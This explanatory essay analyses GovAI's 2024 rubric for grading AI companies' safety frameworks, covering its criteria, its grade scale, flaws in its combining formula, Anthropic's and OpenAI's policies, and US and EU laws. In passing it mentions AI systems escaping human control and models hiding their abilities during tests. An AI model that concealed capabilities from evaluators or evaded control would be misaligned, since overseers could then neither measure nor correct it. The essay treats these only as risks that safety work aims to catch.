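# GovAI's 2024 Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks

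## What AI safety frameworks are and why GovAI proposed grading them

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* is a September 2024 paper by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It proposes a way for governments, academics and civil society to judge AI safety frameworks. These are policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep the risks from their most capable systems acceptable, and companies have also published them under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The rubric has seven criteria, 21 indicators that make the criteria concrete, and a scale of grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The paper grades only five invented frameworks, and the authors encouraged others to grade real ones.

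### What a framework contains

Frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Alaga and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though they concede that these figures are somewhat arbitrary. There is no common standard for how much risk of such an event is acceptable, so each company decides for itself. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still take risks that most people outside it would reject.

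The paper divides a typical framework into four parts. In risk identification, a company works out how its systems could lead to a catastrophe. It writes threat models, which describe who or what would cause the harm and how, and it names the dangerous capabilities a system would need. Risk assessment covers the tests for those capabilities (model evaluations) and the rules for interpreting the results. Companies often try to measure what a person could do with the system that they could not do without it, though in 2024 attempts to tie test scores to real-world ability were at an early stage. Risk mitigation sets the safeguards for each level of capability, usually with "red lines" at which the company must pause until it has made the system safe. Risk governance covers who monitors the company's compliance, who oversees its work, and what outsiders learn about the test results.

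OpenAI's framework shows how the parts connect. METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, quotes the relevant passages from the framework's second version in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may then deploy the model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it must have safeguards in place even during development. How strict these requirements are depends largely on the meaning of "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which OpenAI decides in each case.

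Such triggers have had practical effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Frameworks and their graders before September 2024

Few companies had published AI safety frameworks when the rubric appeared. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a developer of coding models, in July 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily pledging to publish frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Thirteen of them had still not published one. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks and four additional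 signatories.

The Commitments set out three outcomes: companies should manage risks effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably transparent to outsiders. The rubric's three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) roughly correspond to these.

AI companies had received letter grades for their safety policies before GovAI proposed its rubric. In October 2023 the UK government published 42 safety practices for frontier AI, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. Fifteen researchers then scored the policies against the practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues explain the method in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for "maybe" and none for failing, up to a total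 of 84. The reviewers converted each company's percentage into a letter, with A starting at 90% and F covering everything below 50%. Anthropic came first with 82%, a B. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75% and OpenAI 74%, all Cs, while Amazon got an E with 58% and Meta an F with 48%. Schuett, who later co-wrote the GovAI rubric, commented on the review.

The method was quick and open (anyone could change the scores in the spreadsheet), but it mostly measured coverage, and every practice counted the same. Microsoft finished a point ahead of OpenAI even though its answer on scaling up capabilities responsibly only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not yet published. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety",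 which the reviewers thought might mean the wording was too broad.

Other comparisons were narrower. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy assessed Anthropic's policy against the responsible scaling part of the UK guidance, and the research group SaferAI compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's. The closest forerunner of GovAI's rubric was *Scaling AI Safely*, an essay by J. Titus for the Federation of American Scientists. It proposed nine criteria for a robust framework. For example, a framework should state the company's acceptable level of risk in terms of likelihood and severity, define its capability thresholds precisely enough to hold the company to them, and commit in advance to specific mitigations. Titus applied the criteria to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and judged both worth encouraging, but underspecified and not conservative enough.

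Alaga and colleagues regard this essay as the only earlier source of criteria for frameworks, and say their own contribution is a way to distinguish levels of quality. This is fair, except that the Leverhulme review had already issued letter grades. In that 2023 review, a B meant that a company's statement matched a certain share of a government list, whereas a B on one of the rubric's criteria is a grader's judgement that the framework mostly satisfies it and needs only minor improvements. Besides the quality of the plan, the rubric covers whether the company is likely to carry it out and whether third parties can check that it does. This approach relies more heavily on the grader's judgement.

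### The case for grading

The paper's arguments reflect the view that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately judge whether frameworks are adequate, with input from academia and civil society. The body of the paper gives four reasons for grading, and the executive summary adds a fifth.

One reason for grading AI safety frameworks is to find their shortcomings. Keeping the risks of future systems acceptable, with high confidence, is extremely difficult, so early frameworks will almost certainly have serious gaps. Graders may spot these gaps, much as peer reviewers spot errors in a manuscript, and companies can then fix them. It is hard to dispute that gaps will exist, but less clear that grades will lead to fixes. The rubric contains no example commitments, and "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" acknowledges that it indicates what to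 improve but not how. The grader's reasons might help a company make improvements, but a D without them would not help much.

For the hoped-for "race to the top" to happen, companies must care about looking responsible, the grades should be public, and people must see the grading as legitimate. A company with a poor grade must also prefer improving its framework to ignoring or disputing the grade. The paper offered no data on whether companies behave this way. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group had expressed the same hope for a race to the top a year earlier.

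Grades could also inform the public. Few people can evaluate a framework themselves, and companies may engage in "safety washing", presenting their policies as better than they are. An outside grade gives people an assessment that doesn't come from the company. But they then have to trust the graders, and according to the paper, people with the necessary expertise are scarce.

Another reason, given only in the executive summary, is that work on an evaluation scheme can help an industry develop best practices. This is perhaps the least demanding of the arguments, because anyone who writes criteria has to describe a good framework, and companies can use that description even if nobody ever issues a grade.

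The earlier essay from the Federation of American Scientists, however, raises two concerns about frameworks in general. Companies that appear safety-conscious may weaken the perceived need for regulation, and policymakers may come to rely too much on voluntary promises. A good public grade could make this worse by lending outside authority to a private policy. Alaga and his co-authors would presumably reply that they want governments to do the judging in the end. Their remaining argument is that regulators may one day have to assess frameworks, and should start early because the skills and tools will take time to build. They think this holds under two kinds of regulation. Where the law prescribes a specific framework, regulators must check that companies comply with it. Where the law only requires companies to keep risks acceptable, regulators must work out whether a given framework achieves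 this.

### What the law now requires

Legal requirements soon followed. Distinguishing two kinds of review helps show whether these requirements support the argument. An adequacy review assesses whether a framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks, while a compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework says.

California has mostly legislated for compliance. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law a year after the rubric appeared and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million must write, publish, implement and comply with a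 framework. It must describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using their own models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to comply with its own framework.

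The statute sets no minimum standard for these approaches. A company must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the state does not specify where they should lie. No agency is responsible for approving or rating frameworks. The arrangement fits neither of the two kinds of regulation in the GovAI paper, because the company writes the rules and the state enforces them. It may also reward companies for promising little, since that leaves them fewer commitments to breach.

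Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) read the law more generously in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it. They describe an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. Verifying how well the practices work would come close to an adequacy review. But they also list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementation, and officials can verify very little in a vague document.

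New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The frameworks it requires cover the same ten topics as California's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' frameworks identical. But the bill text from the New York State Senate requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which could give officials stronger grounds to object to a framework with little detail. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can make rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The act does not tell the office to judge their quality, but if it collected them, it could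 compare them.

The European Union comes closest to the situation that Alaga and his co-authors had in mind. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's safety chapter, which the institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also justify their criteria for acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. At least once a year, they must themselves assess both the "adequacy" of the framework and their "adherence" to it. They must also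 give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

Signatories' frameworks must be state of the art, so to enforce the rules the AI Office will sometimes have to judge a framework's quality as well as check that it exists. The safety chapter does not call for the Office to grade frameworks or publish a verdict on each. The Office's powers to enforce the act have applied since August 2, 2026, and include requests for information, access to models and fines of up to 3% of global turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its first choice, with these powers to be used where dialogue falls short.

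Capacity may limit the EU AI Office more than its mandate does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the Office expand its supervisory capacity for general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. These shortages support GovAI's advice to build the skills early, even though two of the three jurisdictions have so far given their regulators no explicit duty to use them.

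## The seven criteria and their 21 indicators

An official using the GovAI rubric would give a framework seven grades, one for each criterion, with the indicators as a guide. Alaga and colleagues sort the criteria into three categories: effectiveness (would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?), adherence (will the company follow it?) and assurance (can third parties confirm both?).

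| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | **Credibility**: How likely is the framework, if followed, to keep risks acceptable? | *Causal pathways*: Is there a clear explanation of how it would do so? *Empirical evidence*: Do experiments or case studies support the explanation? *Expert opinion*: Do relevant experts find it credible? |
| Effectiveness | **Robustness**: Does the framework account for uncertainties? | *Safety margins*: Are they adequate? *Redundancies*: Does the company use several complementary methods to find and reduce risks? *Stress testing*: Does it test the framework against possible failures? *Revisions*: Does it keep reviewing the framework and update it where appropriate? |
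| Adherence | **Feasibility**: How difficult is it to meet the commitments? | *Difficulty*: How hard are the required measures in themselves? *Competence*: Does the company have the necessary knowledge, skills and experience? *Resources*: Does it allocate enough time, money and talent? |
| Adherence | **Compliance**: How likely is the company to keep its commitments? | *Ownership*: Is it clear who is responsible for implementing the framework? *Incentives*: Do those people have reasons to comply? *Monitoring*: Does the company check whether they comply? *Oversight*: Do specific people or teams oversee the implementation? |
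| Adherence | **Empowerment**: Do the people who implement the framework have the power to do so? | *Access to resources*: Can they get what they need? *Autonomy*: Are they sufficiently free from interference? |
| Assurance | **Transparency**: Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | *Clarity*: Is the wording clear? *Comprehensiveness*: Do the descriptions cover all the key elements? *Rationales*: Does the company explain its choices? |
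| Assurance | **External scrutiny**: Do third parties scrutinize the framework? | *Expert review*: Do independent experts review its effectiveness? *Implementation audits*: Do third parties audit how the company carries it out? |

Of the rubric's three categories, the middle one, adherence, matches its Seoul outcome least closely. That outcome is accountability, and a company can be accountable to its board or a regulator and still break its commitments. The rubric also places outside audits, which do a lot to make a company accountable, under assurance.

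Two errors in the paper's tables could mislead anyone who relies on them alone. The table of sample grades has the heading "Implementation" where it should have "Adherence". The table of indicators gives clarity the question that belongs to comprehensiveness, so a grader who copied it would assess completeness twice and miss vague commitments. The body of the paper has the right question and describes clear commitments as understandable, precise, concise and consistent.

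The rubric is inconsistent about whether it grades a document or a company. In the tables, external scrutiny depends on whether third parties scrutinize the framework, but in the body text it depends on whether the framework explicitly commits to such scrutiny. A company that promised yearly audits but never held one would do badly by the tables' definition, even though it would do well by the one in the body text.

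### Where the criteria overlap

Credibility and robustness both concern whether the plan would work. Suppose a company relies on a classifier, a program that screens what users ask a model and what it answers, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. If the classifier blocked nearly all such requests in experiments, that would support the framework's credibility. Robustness depends on what happens if those experiments were misleading, or if the company's tests never detected that the model had the dangerous knowledge. Adding a second safeguard would improve robustness, as would switching on the classifier before the model reaches the threshold.

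Taken literally, the definition of credibility already includes robustness, because a plan that stops working after one failed test is unlikely to keep risks acceptable. The indicators separate the two criteria better than the definitions do. Alaga and his co-authors also warn that robustness has drawbacks and that some extra precautions may not reduce risk enough to justify them, so a bigger safety margin doesn't always deserve a better grade.

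Feasibility measures how difficult it is for a company to keep its commitments, so a high grade means low difficulty. Compliance is about whether the company will keep them. Companies sometimes miss easy commitments. In an October 2024 entry in the public log for its framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the safety risk minimal, said the delay had made the evaluations better, and extended the interval to six months. A grader could count the admission as evidence of monitoring, which supports compliance. The longer interval improves feasibility only because the company now has less to do.

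Ownership means that someone has the job of implementing the framework, and oversight means that someone checks on them. Ideally, according to the paper, these are different people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the company's framework, a single Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of possible breaches. This makes ownership clear, but the officer partly checks their own work. Anthropic limits the problem by letting staff report breaches to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

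The "resources" indicator (feasibility) and the "access to resources" indicator (empowerment) partly overlap. Both include time, funding, and social and political capital, so a company that underfunds its safety team could lose marks under both criteria. They still differ, since a company may set aside a generous budget that its safety staff can't use without weeks of approvals. The paper mentions this sort of red tape only under empowerment. Graders could avoid most of the double counting by judging the size of the budget under feasibility and the obstacles to using it under empowerment.

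One good outside review could raise four of the seven grades, a larger overlap that the paper does not discuss. Hiring independent experts to attack a company's framework counts as stress testing under robustness and as expert review under external scrutiny. If the experts approve of the framework, their opinion supports its credibility, and if the company publishes the results, its transparency improves.

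### Why an ideal framework might be infeasible

Alaga and his co-authors call credibility an objective measure, which means graders should judge it against the actual risk and need not follow existing best practice. If the whole industry relied on the same inadequate safeguards, every framework would deserve a poor grade. They allow that the ideal framework might even lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, which presumably means something close to a mathematical proof.

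Such a framework could get an A for credibility. For this criterion, graders assume that the company follows its framework, and a company that followed this one would train no dangerous models in the meantime. The causal pathway is short and doesn't depend on evaluations detecting every dangerous capability.

Feasibility would probably get a poor grade. On this criterion, graders consider whether the necessary science exists, whether it will exist by the time the company needs it, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. No AI company has such a proof for a frontier model. Graders are also supposed to consider a company's constraints, and a business that depends on selling new models would struggle to stop training them for an unknown number of years, even though not training a model is easy in itself. By contrast, a framework that only lists what the company already does is perfectly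 feasible but may do little about the risk.

However, it may be hard to keep industry practice out of the grades. Alaga and his co-authors treat agreement among experts as a sign that a framework is state of the art, and under "revisions" they want frameworks to reflect industry best practices. They rank expert opinion below empirical evidence because experts can be biased, but they also expect that scientific evidence often won't exist yet. A grade for credibility may therefore rest largely on expert opinion.

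### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had to choose between ambitious commitments and achievable ones when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. It had earlier described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. GovAI researchers Williams and Freund explain in their commentary on the new version, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that this implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. But the commitment always had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

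Version 3.0 drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Strong protection against state-backed theft of its models is now only in the second set. The company still promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field in building what it calls "highly capable" models. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

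Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement of the new version that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but even an extensive laboratory trial did not establish that it is high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards it might have needed at higher levels could be impossible for one company to build. It considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it settled on commitments that are "difficult but still achievable".

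Williams and Freund did not grade the policy with the rubric, but a grader who did might well lower its mark for credibility. Anthropic says the industry-wide recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, but it doesn't promise to follow them. It could follow version 3.0 fully and still release a model whose risks it considered too high, as long as it explained why. Williams and Freund were less worried about this than some other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In the rubric's terms, that is a doubt about adherence. It would have been a reason to lower the old policy's mark for compliance, but it doesn't make the new policy more credible.

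Anthropic's argument about competitors shows that the definition of credibility is incomplete. The paper refers to keeping risks "to an acceptable level" but doesn't specify whether a grader should consider the company's own models or the effect of its policy on the whole industry. If only its own models count, dropping the commitment to pause lowers the grade. But if the grader considers the whole industry, and Anthropic is right that pausing alone could make the world less safe, the old commitment may never have deserved a high grade.

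Feasibility would probably rise. The new framework includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an internal system that could get around Anthropic's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Some goals were easier, such as launching research projects on security, which takes much less work than making the models secure.

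Anthropic might deserve a better compliance grade because its incentives have changed. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause, so it had a reason not to admit it. That reason is now weaker. But Williams and Freund report that some people trust Anthropic's commitments less after the change, and the rubric doesn't account well for this worry. Compliance concerns a company's current commitments, and a company that rewrites a commitment before it becomes inconvenient hasn't broken it. The "revisions" indicator even favors frequent updates, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had already reached version 3.4 by July. Only the words "where appropriate" would let a grader object to an update that weakened the framework.

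The evidence on other robustness indicators is mixed. Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities and now does so for only one, which leaves a smaller safety margin. However, it kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better ones if they would cost it no more. Its grade for empowerment would change little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which would give a grader a definite commitment to assess.

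Anthropic has the strongest case for better grades under assurance. Every three to six months, it now publishes Risk Reports that cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In these reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. Clarity may have suffered, because Anthropic replaced lists of required controls with a request for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. It concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

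Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself decided whether both conditions were met, and Williams and Freund concluded that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". Two months later, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request reviews and approve the reviewers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Version 3.0 also provides for a third-party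 review about once a year that covers only whether the company followed its main procedures.

Anthropic then paused, at least in part. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company announced on November 30, 2026, that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A voluntary pause may reduce risk as much as a promised one while it lasts, but it would do little for the framework's credibility grade because the framework doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause again.

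### What OpenAI's framework demands

A company can keep all its commitments and achieve little if the commitments leave it free to do what it likes. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that OpenAI is in roughly this position. They use affordance theory, which studies how an object makes actions easier or harder for different people. In their version, a policy can request or demand an action, encourage or discourage it, allow it, or refuse it. They apply these terms to the passages in OpenAI's April 2025 framework about three sets of decision-makers: the leadership (the chief executive or a designee), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee.

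They concluded that the framework requests evaluations in three areas of risk but makes none mandatory. The leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations or make decisions without it, and in the framework's words, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group and decides how much money and staff the work gets.

The finding about who can overrule whom is the most useful part of the analysis. The claim that OpenAI demands nothing is less informative, because Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for requirements that nobody can work around. They point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but this is true of every voluntary framework, so by this standard none of them could demand anything. They also criticize OpenAI for prioritizing only three of the 24 kinds of risk in a general catalogue, which includes unfair discrimination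 and environmental harm. A framework for catastrophic risks need not cover those, and OpenAI tests separately for some other problems, such as bias and hallucinations.

OpenAI can also cite checks that the paper's title leaves out. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions or order a different course. If a competitor releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming the release, and only if it judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Releasing a model above the "High" threshold with no safeguards would be a breach.

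But suppose the advisory group recommends an additional safeguard, and the chief executive rejects it and releases the model. The company has still followed its framework unless the board steps in, because the leadership can decide which safeguards are sufficient. It could get good grades for feasibility and compliance, since commitments that leave this much discretion are easy to keep, but readers would learn almost nothing about the risk from those grades.

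A careful grader can partly correct for this when grading credibility. The phrase "if adhered to" covers everything the framework permits, including the least cautious option, so the grade should reflect that option as well as what the company presumably intends to do. The autonomy indicator also helps, because a safety group that the leadership appoints and can bypass has little protection from competing interests.

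## How grades are assigned and combined

Graders give a framework one of six letter grades on each criterion. Alaga and colleagues define each grade by how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes.

| Grade | Criterion satisfied | Room for improvement | Effort, given the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (gold standard) | Fully | Marginal | Clearly enough |
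| **B** | Mostly | Minor | Apparently enough |
| **C** | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short of enough |
| **D** | Partially | Major | Not enough |
| **E** | Minimally | Weaknesses that cast doubt on the whole framework | Clearly not enough |
| **F** (substandard) | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from enough |

Only companies with an A or a B have made enough effort given the stakes, so a C is not a respectable average.

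The three tests can lead to different grades. Suppose a company works very hard on robustness. It pays outsiders to attack its framework, uses two independent safeguards against weapons misuse and reviews everything each quarter. But no one has yet found a reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests, so the company's safety margins are mostly guesswork. It would get a D for partially satisfying the criterion and having major improvements to make, but a B or even an A for effort. The paper has no rule for settling this, and compromising on a C doesn't work because a C would mean that the effort fell short. Graders should probably let the first test decide and use effort only for close calls, since trying hard to prevent a catastrophe doesn't in itself make one less likely.

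GovAI's Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks acknowledges that graders may struggle to tell the tiers apart, especially in the middle. Much of the difference between a C and a D depends on whether the room for improvement is "notable" or "major".

The paper's sample table gives 35 grades to five invented frameworks, and 27 of those grades are D or lower. The only A goes to Framework 5 for transparency. The same framework gets a D for credibility, which illustrates that a company can explain an inadequate plan very clearly.

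### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and his co-authors prefer to grade the criteria because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long, and grading only the three categories or the whole framework would lose important nuances. They suggest three ways to produce the grades.

In a survey, organizers send independent experts in government, academia and civil society a questionnaire that briefly describes each criterion and lists its indicators. The experts give each criterion a grade from A to F, and may also explain their grades, name their main uncertainties and suggest improvements. The organizers then report the average grade for each criterion, ideally with the spread of grades and the reasons behind them. A survey takes less work than a Delphi study, gives a clear result and draws on expertise that people find hard to put into words. However, its rigid format leaves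 little room for context or discussion.

The spread of grades matters because an average can hide disagreement. If half the experts give a framework a B for credibility and the other half give it an E, the average falls between C and D, though no expert chose either grade. Publishing the suggested improvements would also help, since a company can't learn how to improve from the grades alone.

A Delphi study begins with the same questionnaire, but the experts must give reasons for their grades. They then receive the combined grades and anonymized summaries of everyone's reasoning, discuss them in a workshop and may revise their grades. The organizers can repeat the process until the experts agree, though agreement isn't required. The final report covers where the experts agreed and disagreed, and assesses the framework as a whole. Experts have to engage with arguments they hadn't considered,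 which is valuable in a field without settled best practices. However, workshops take time to arrange, so fewer people may take part, and participants may follow the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Anonymizing the summaries reduces that risk, but the workshop partly undoes this because participants hear who holds which view.

Both methods need many experts. The authors would like more than 20 for a survey, but they acknowledge that few people have the necessary expertise, particularly for assessing credibility and robustness. They list a second limitation, that qualities such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree about the same framework. They call this "partly a feature rather than a bug", since it may be hard to specify in advance what a good framework contains, and they invite others to develop indicators that are easier to assess. A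 larger panel would average out some of the disagreement, but it wouldn't make up for information that none of the experts have.

An audit can supply facts that graders lack. A company might commission a university, a civil society organization, an audit firm or a group of individual experts to conduct one, using the rubric as the standard. The auditors would see confidential information and could interview key staff, examine financial documents and visit the company's offices to watch or run safety tests. In return, they would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

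"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" says this access is particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. The last three make up the adherence category, and outsiders can hardly judge them from public documents. Readers can learn from a framework who is responsible for implementing it, but usually not whether that person's bonus depends on release dates, how many people work on safety or how often the product team overrules them. Outsiders can partly judge credibility, because they can examine the published reasoning but not the unpublished test results. They can grade transparency well, perhaps better than auditors, who may find a vague passage clear because they already know what the company means.

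Audits take more time than the other methods and may cost more, and they work only if the company cooperates and doesn't interfere. The paper doesn't discuss the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays the people who grade it. Confidentiality may also prevent auditors from telling the public why a company deserves a D for compliance.

### Combining seven grades into one

Alaga and his co-authors advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. But they expect readers to average the seven grades in their heads anyway, giving each the same weight, so they think a formula for an overall grade might be important after all. They offer a possible one in a footnote, without a worked example. The calculations below, which are not theirs, count an A as 5, a B as 4 and so on down to 0 for an F. This assumes that the steps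 between grades are equal.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a framework that gets an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five. Such a framework would not be praiseworthy, according to the paper, because the plan wouldn't work however faithfully the company followed it. Yet its average would be 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.57, which is between a C and a B. Only two of the seven grades are for effectiveness, fewer than for adherence, so a simple average favors companies that reliably carry out their plans, even if the plans are bad.

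The formula in the footnote multiplies the categories:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

If each category's score is the average of its criteria and all the weights are 1, the same framework gets 0 × 5 × 5 = 0. Multiplication suits effectiveness and adherence because a plan reduces risk only if it would work and the company follows it, much as the probability of two things both happening is a product. It suits assurance less well, because a secret plan might still keep people safe. Such a plan would get zero overall if it scored zero for assurance, which makes sense only if the overall grade measures how much confidence outsiders can have in the company.

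The weights, however, don't do their job. The authors want them to make some categories count for more, but multiplying a category by a constant multiplies every framework's total by the same constant. The ranking cannot change. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power. Take two frameworks with these scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance:

| Calculation | Framework X (2, 4, 4) | Framework Y (3, 3, 3) |
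|---|---|---|
| No weights | 32 | 27 |
| Weights of 3, 1 and 1 | 96 | 81 |
| Exponents of 3, 1 and 1 | 128 | 243 |

Framework X leads by the same ratio with or without the weights. With the exponents, Framework Y leads because its plan is better. Weights would also work if graders added the category scores instead of multiplying them, but then a high score in one category could again make up for a zero in another.

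Averaging within a category can hide a failure even when the categories are multiplied. A framework with an F for credibility and an A for everything else gets 2.5 for effectiveness and a total of 62.5. One with a B for every criterion gets only slightly more, 64, even though its plan is mostly sound and the first framework's is worthless. Multiplying all seven grades would fix this, but a single F, even for empowerment, would reduce the total to zero. Capping the overall grade at the grade for credibility might work better.

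"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" says that its list of criteria is probably incomplete and that some of the missing factors may prove critical. Even straight As would therefore not show that a framework was good enough, however the grades were combined.

### Third-party compliance reviews

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), Schuett and thirteen co-authors cite the rubric paper as one of several that recommend outside reviews, and add the practical guidance they found missing. They cover only compliance reviews and leave adequacy reviews to other work, whereas an audit with the GovAI rubric would cover both. They prefer the word "review" because "audit" often implies a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

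They describe three levels of ambition for a company that wants such a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| **Evidence** | Documents on how the company is supposed to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
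| **Method** | Use the framework as it stands | Turn it into a short list of controls to check | Turn it into a comprehensive list of controls |
| **Published result** | Only that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| **Response to a breach** | No delays | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until the key areas comply |
| **Timing** | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

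At the two higher levels, key stakeholders also receive a more detailed report in private.

The public would learn very little from a minimalist review, because accountants would compare a company's organization charts with a framework that may be vague, and nobody outside would learn the result. The list of controls is a substantial improvement because someone has to decide what would count as keeping each promise. For a commitment to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, that decision comes close to judging adequacy, so the two kinds of review may be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

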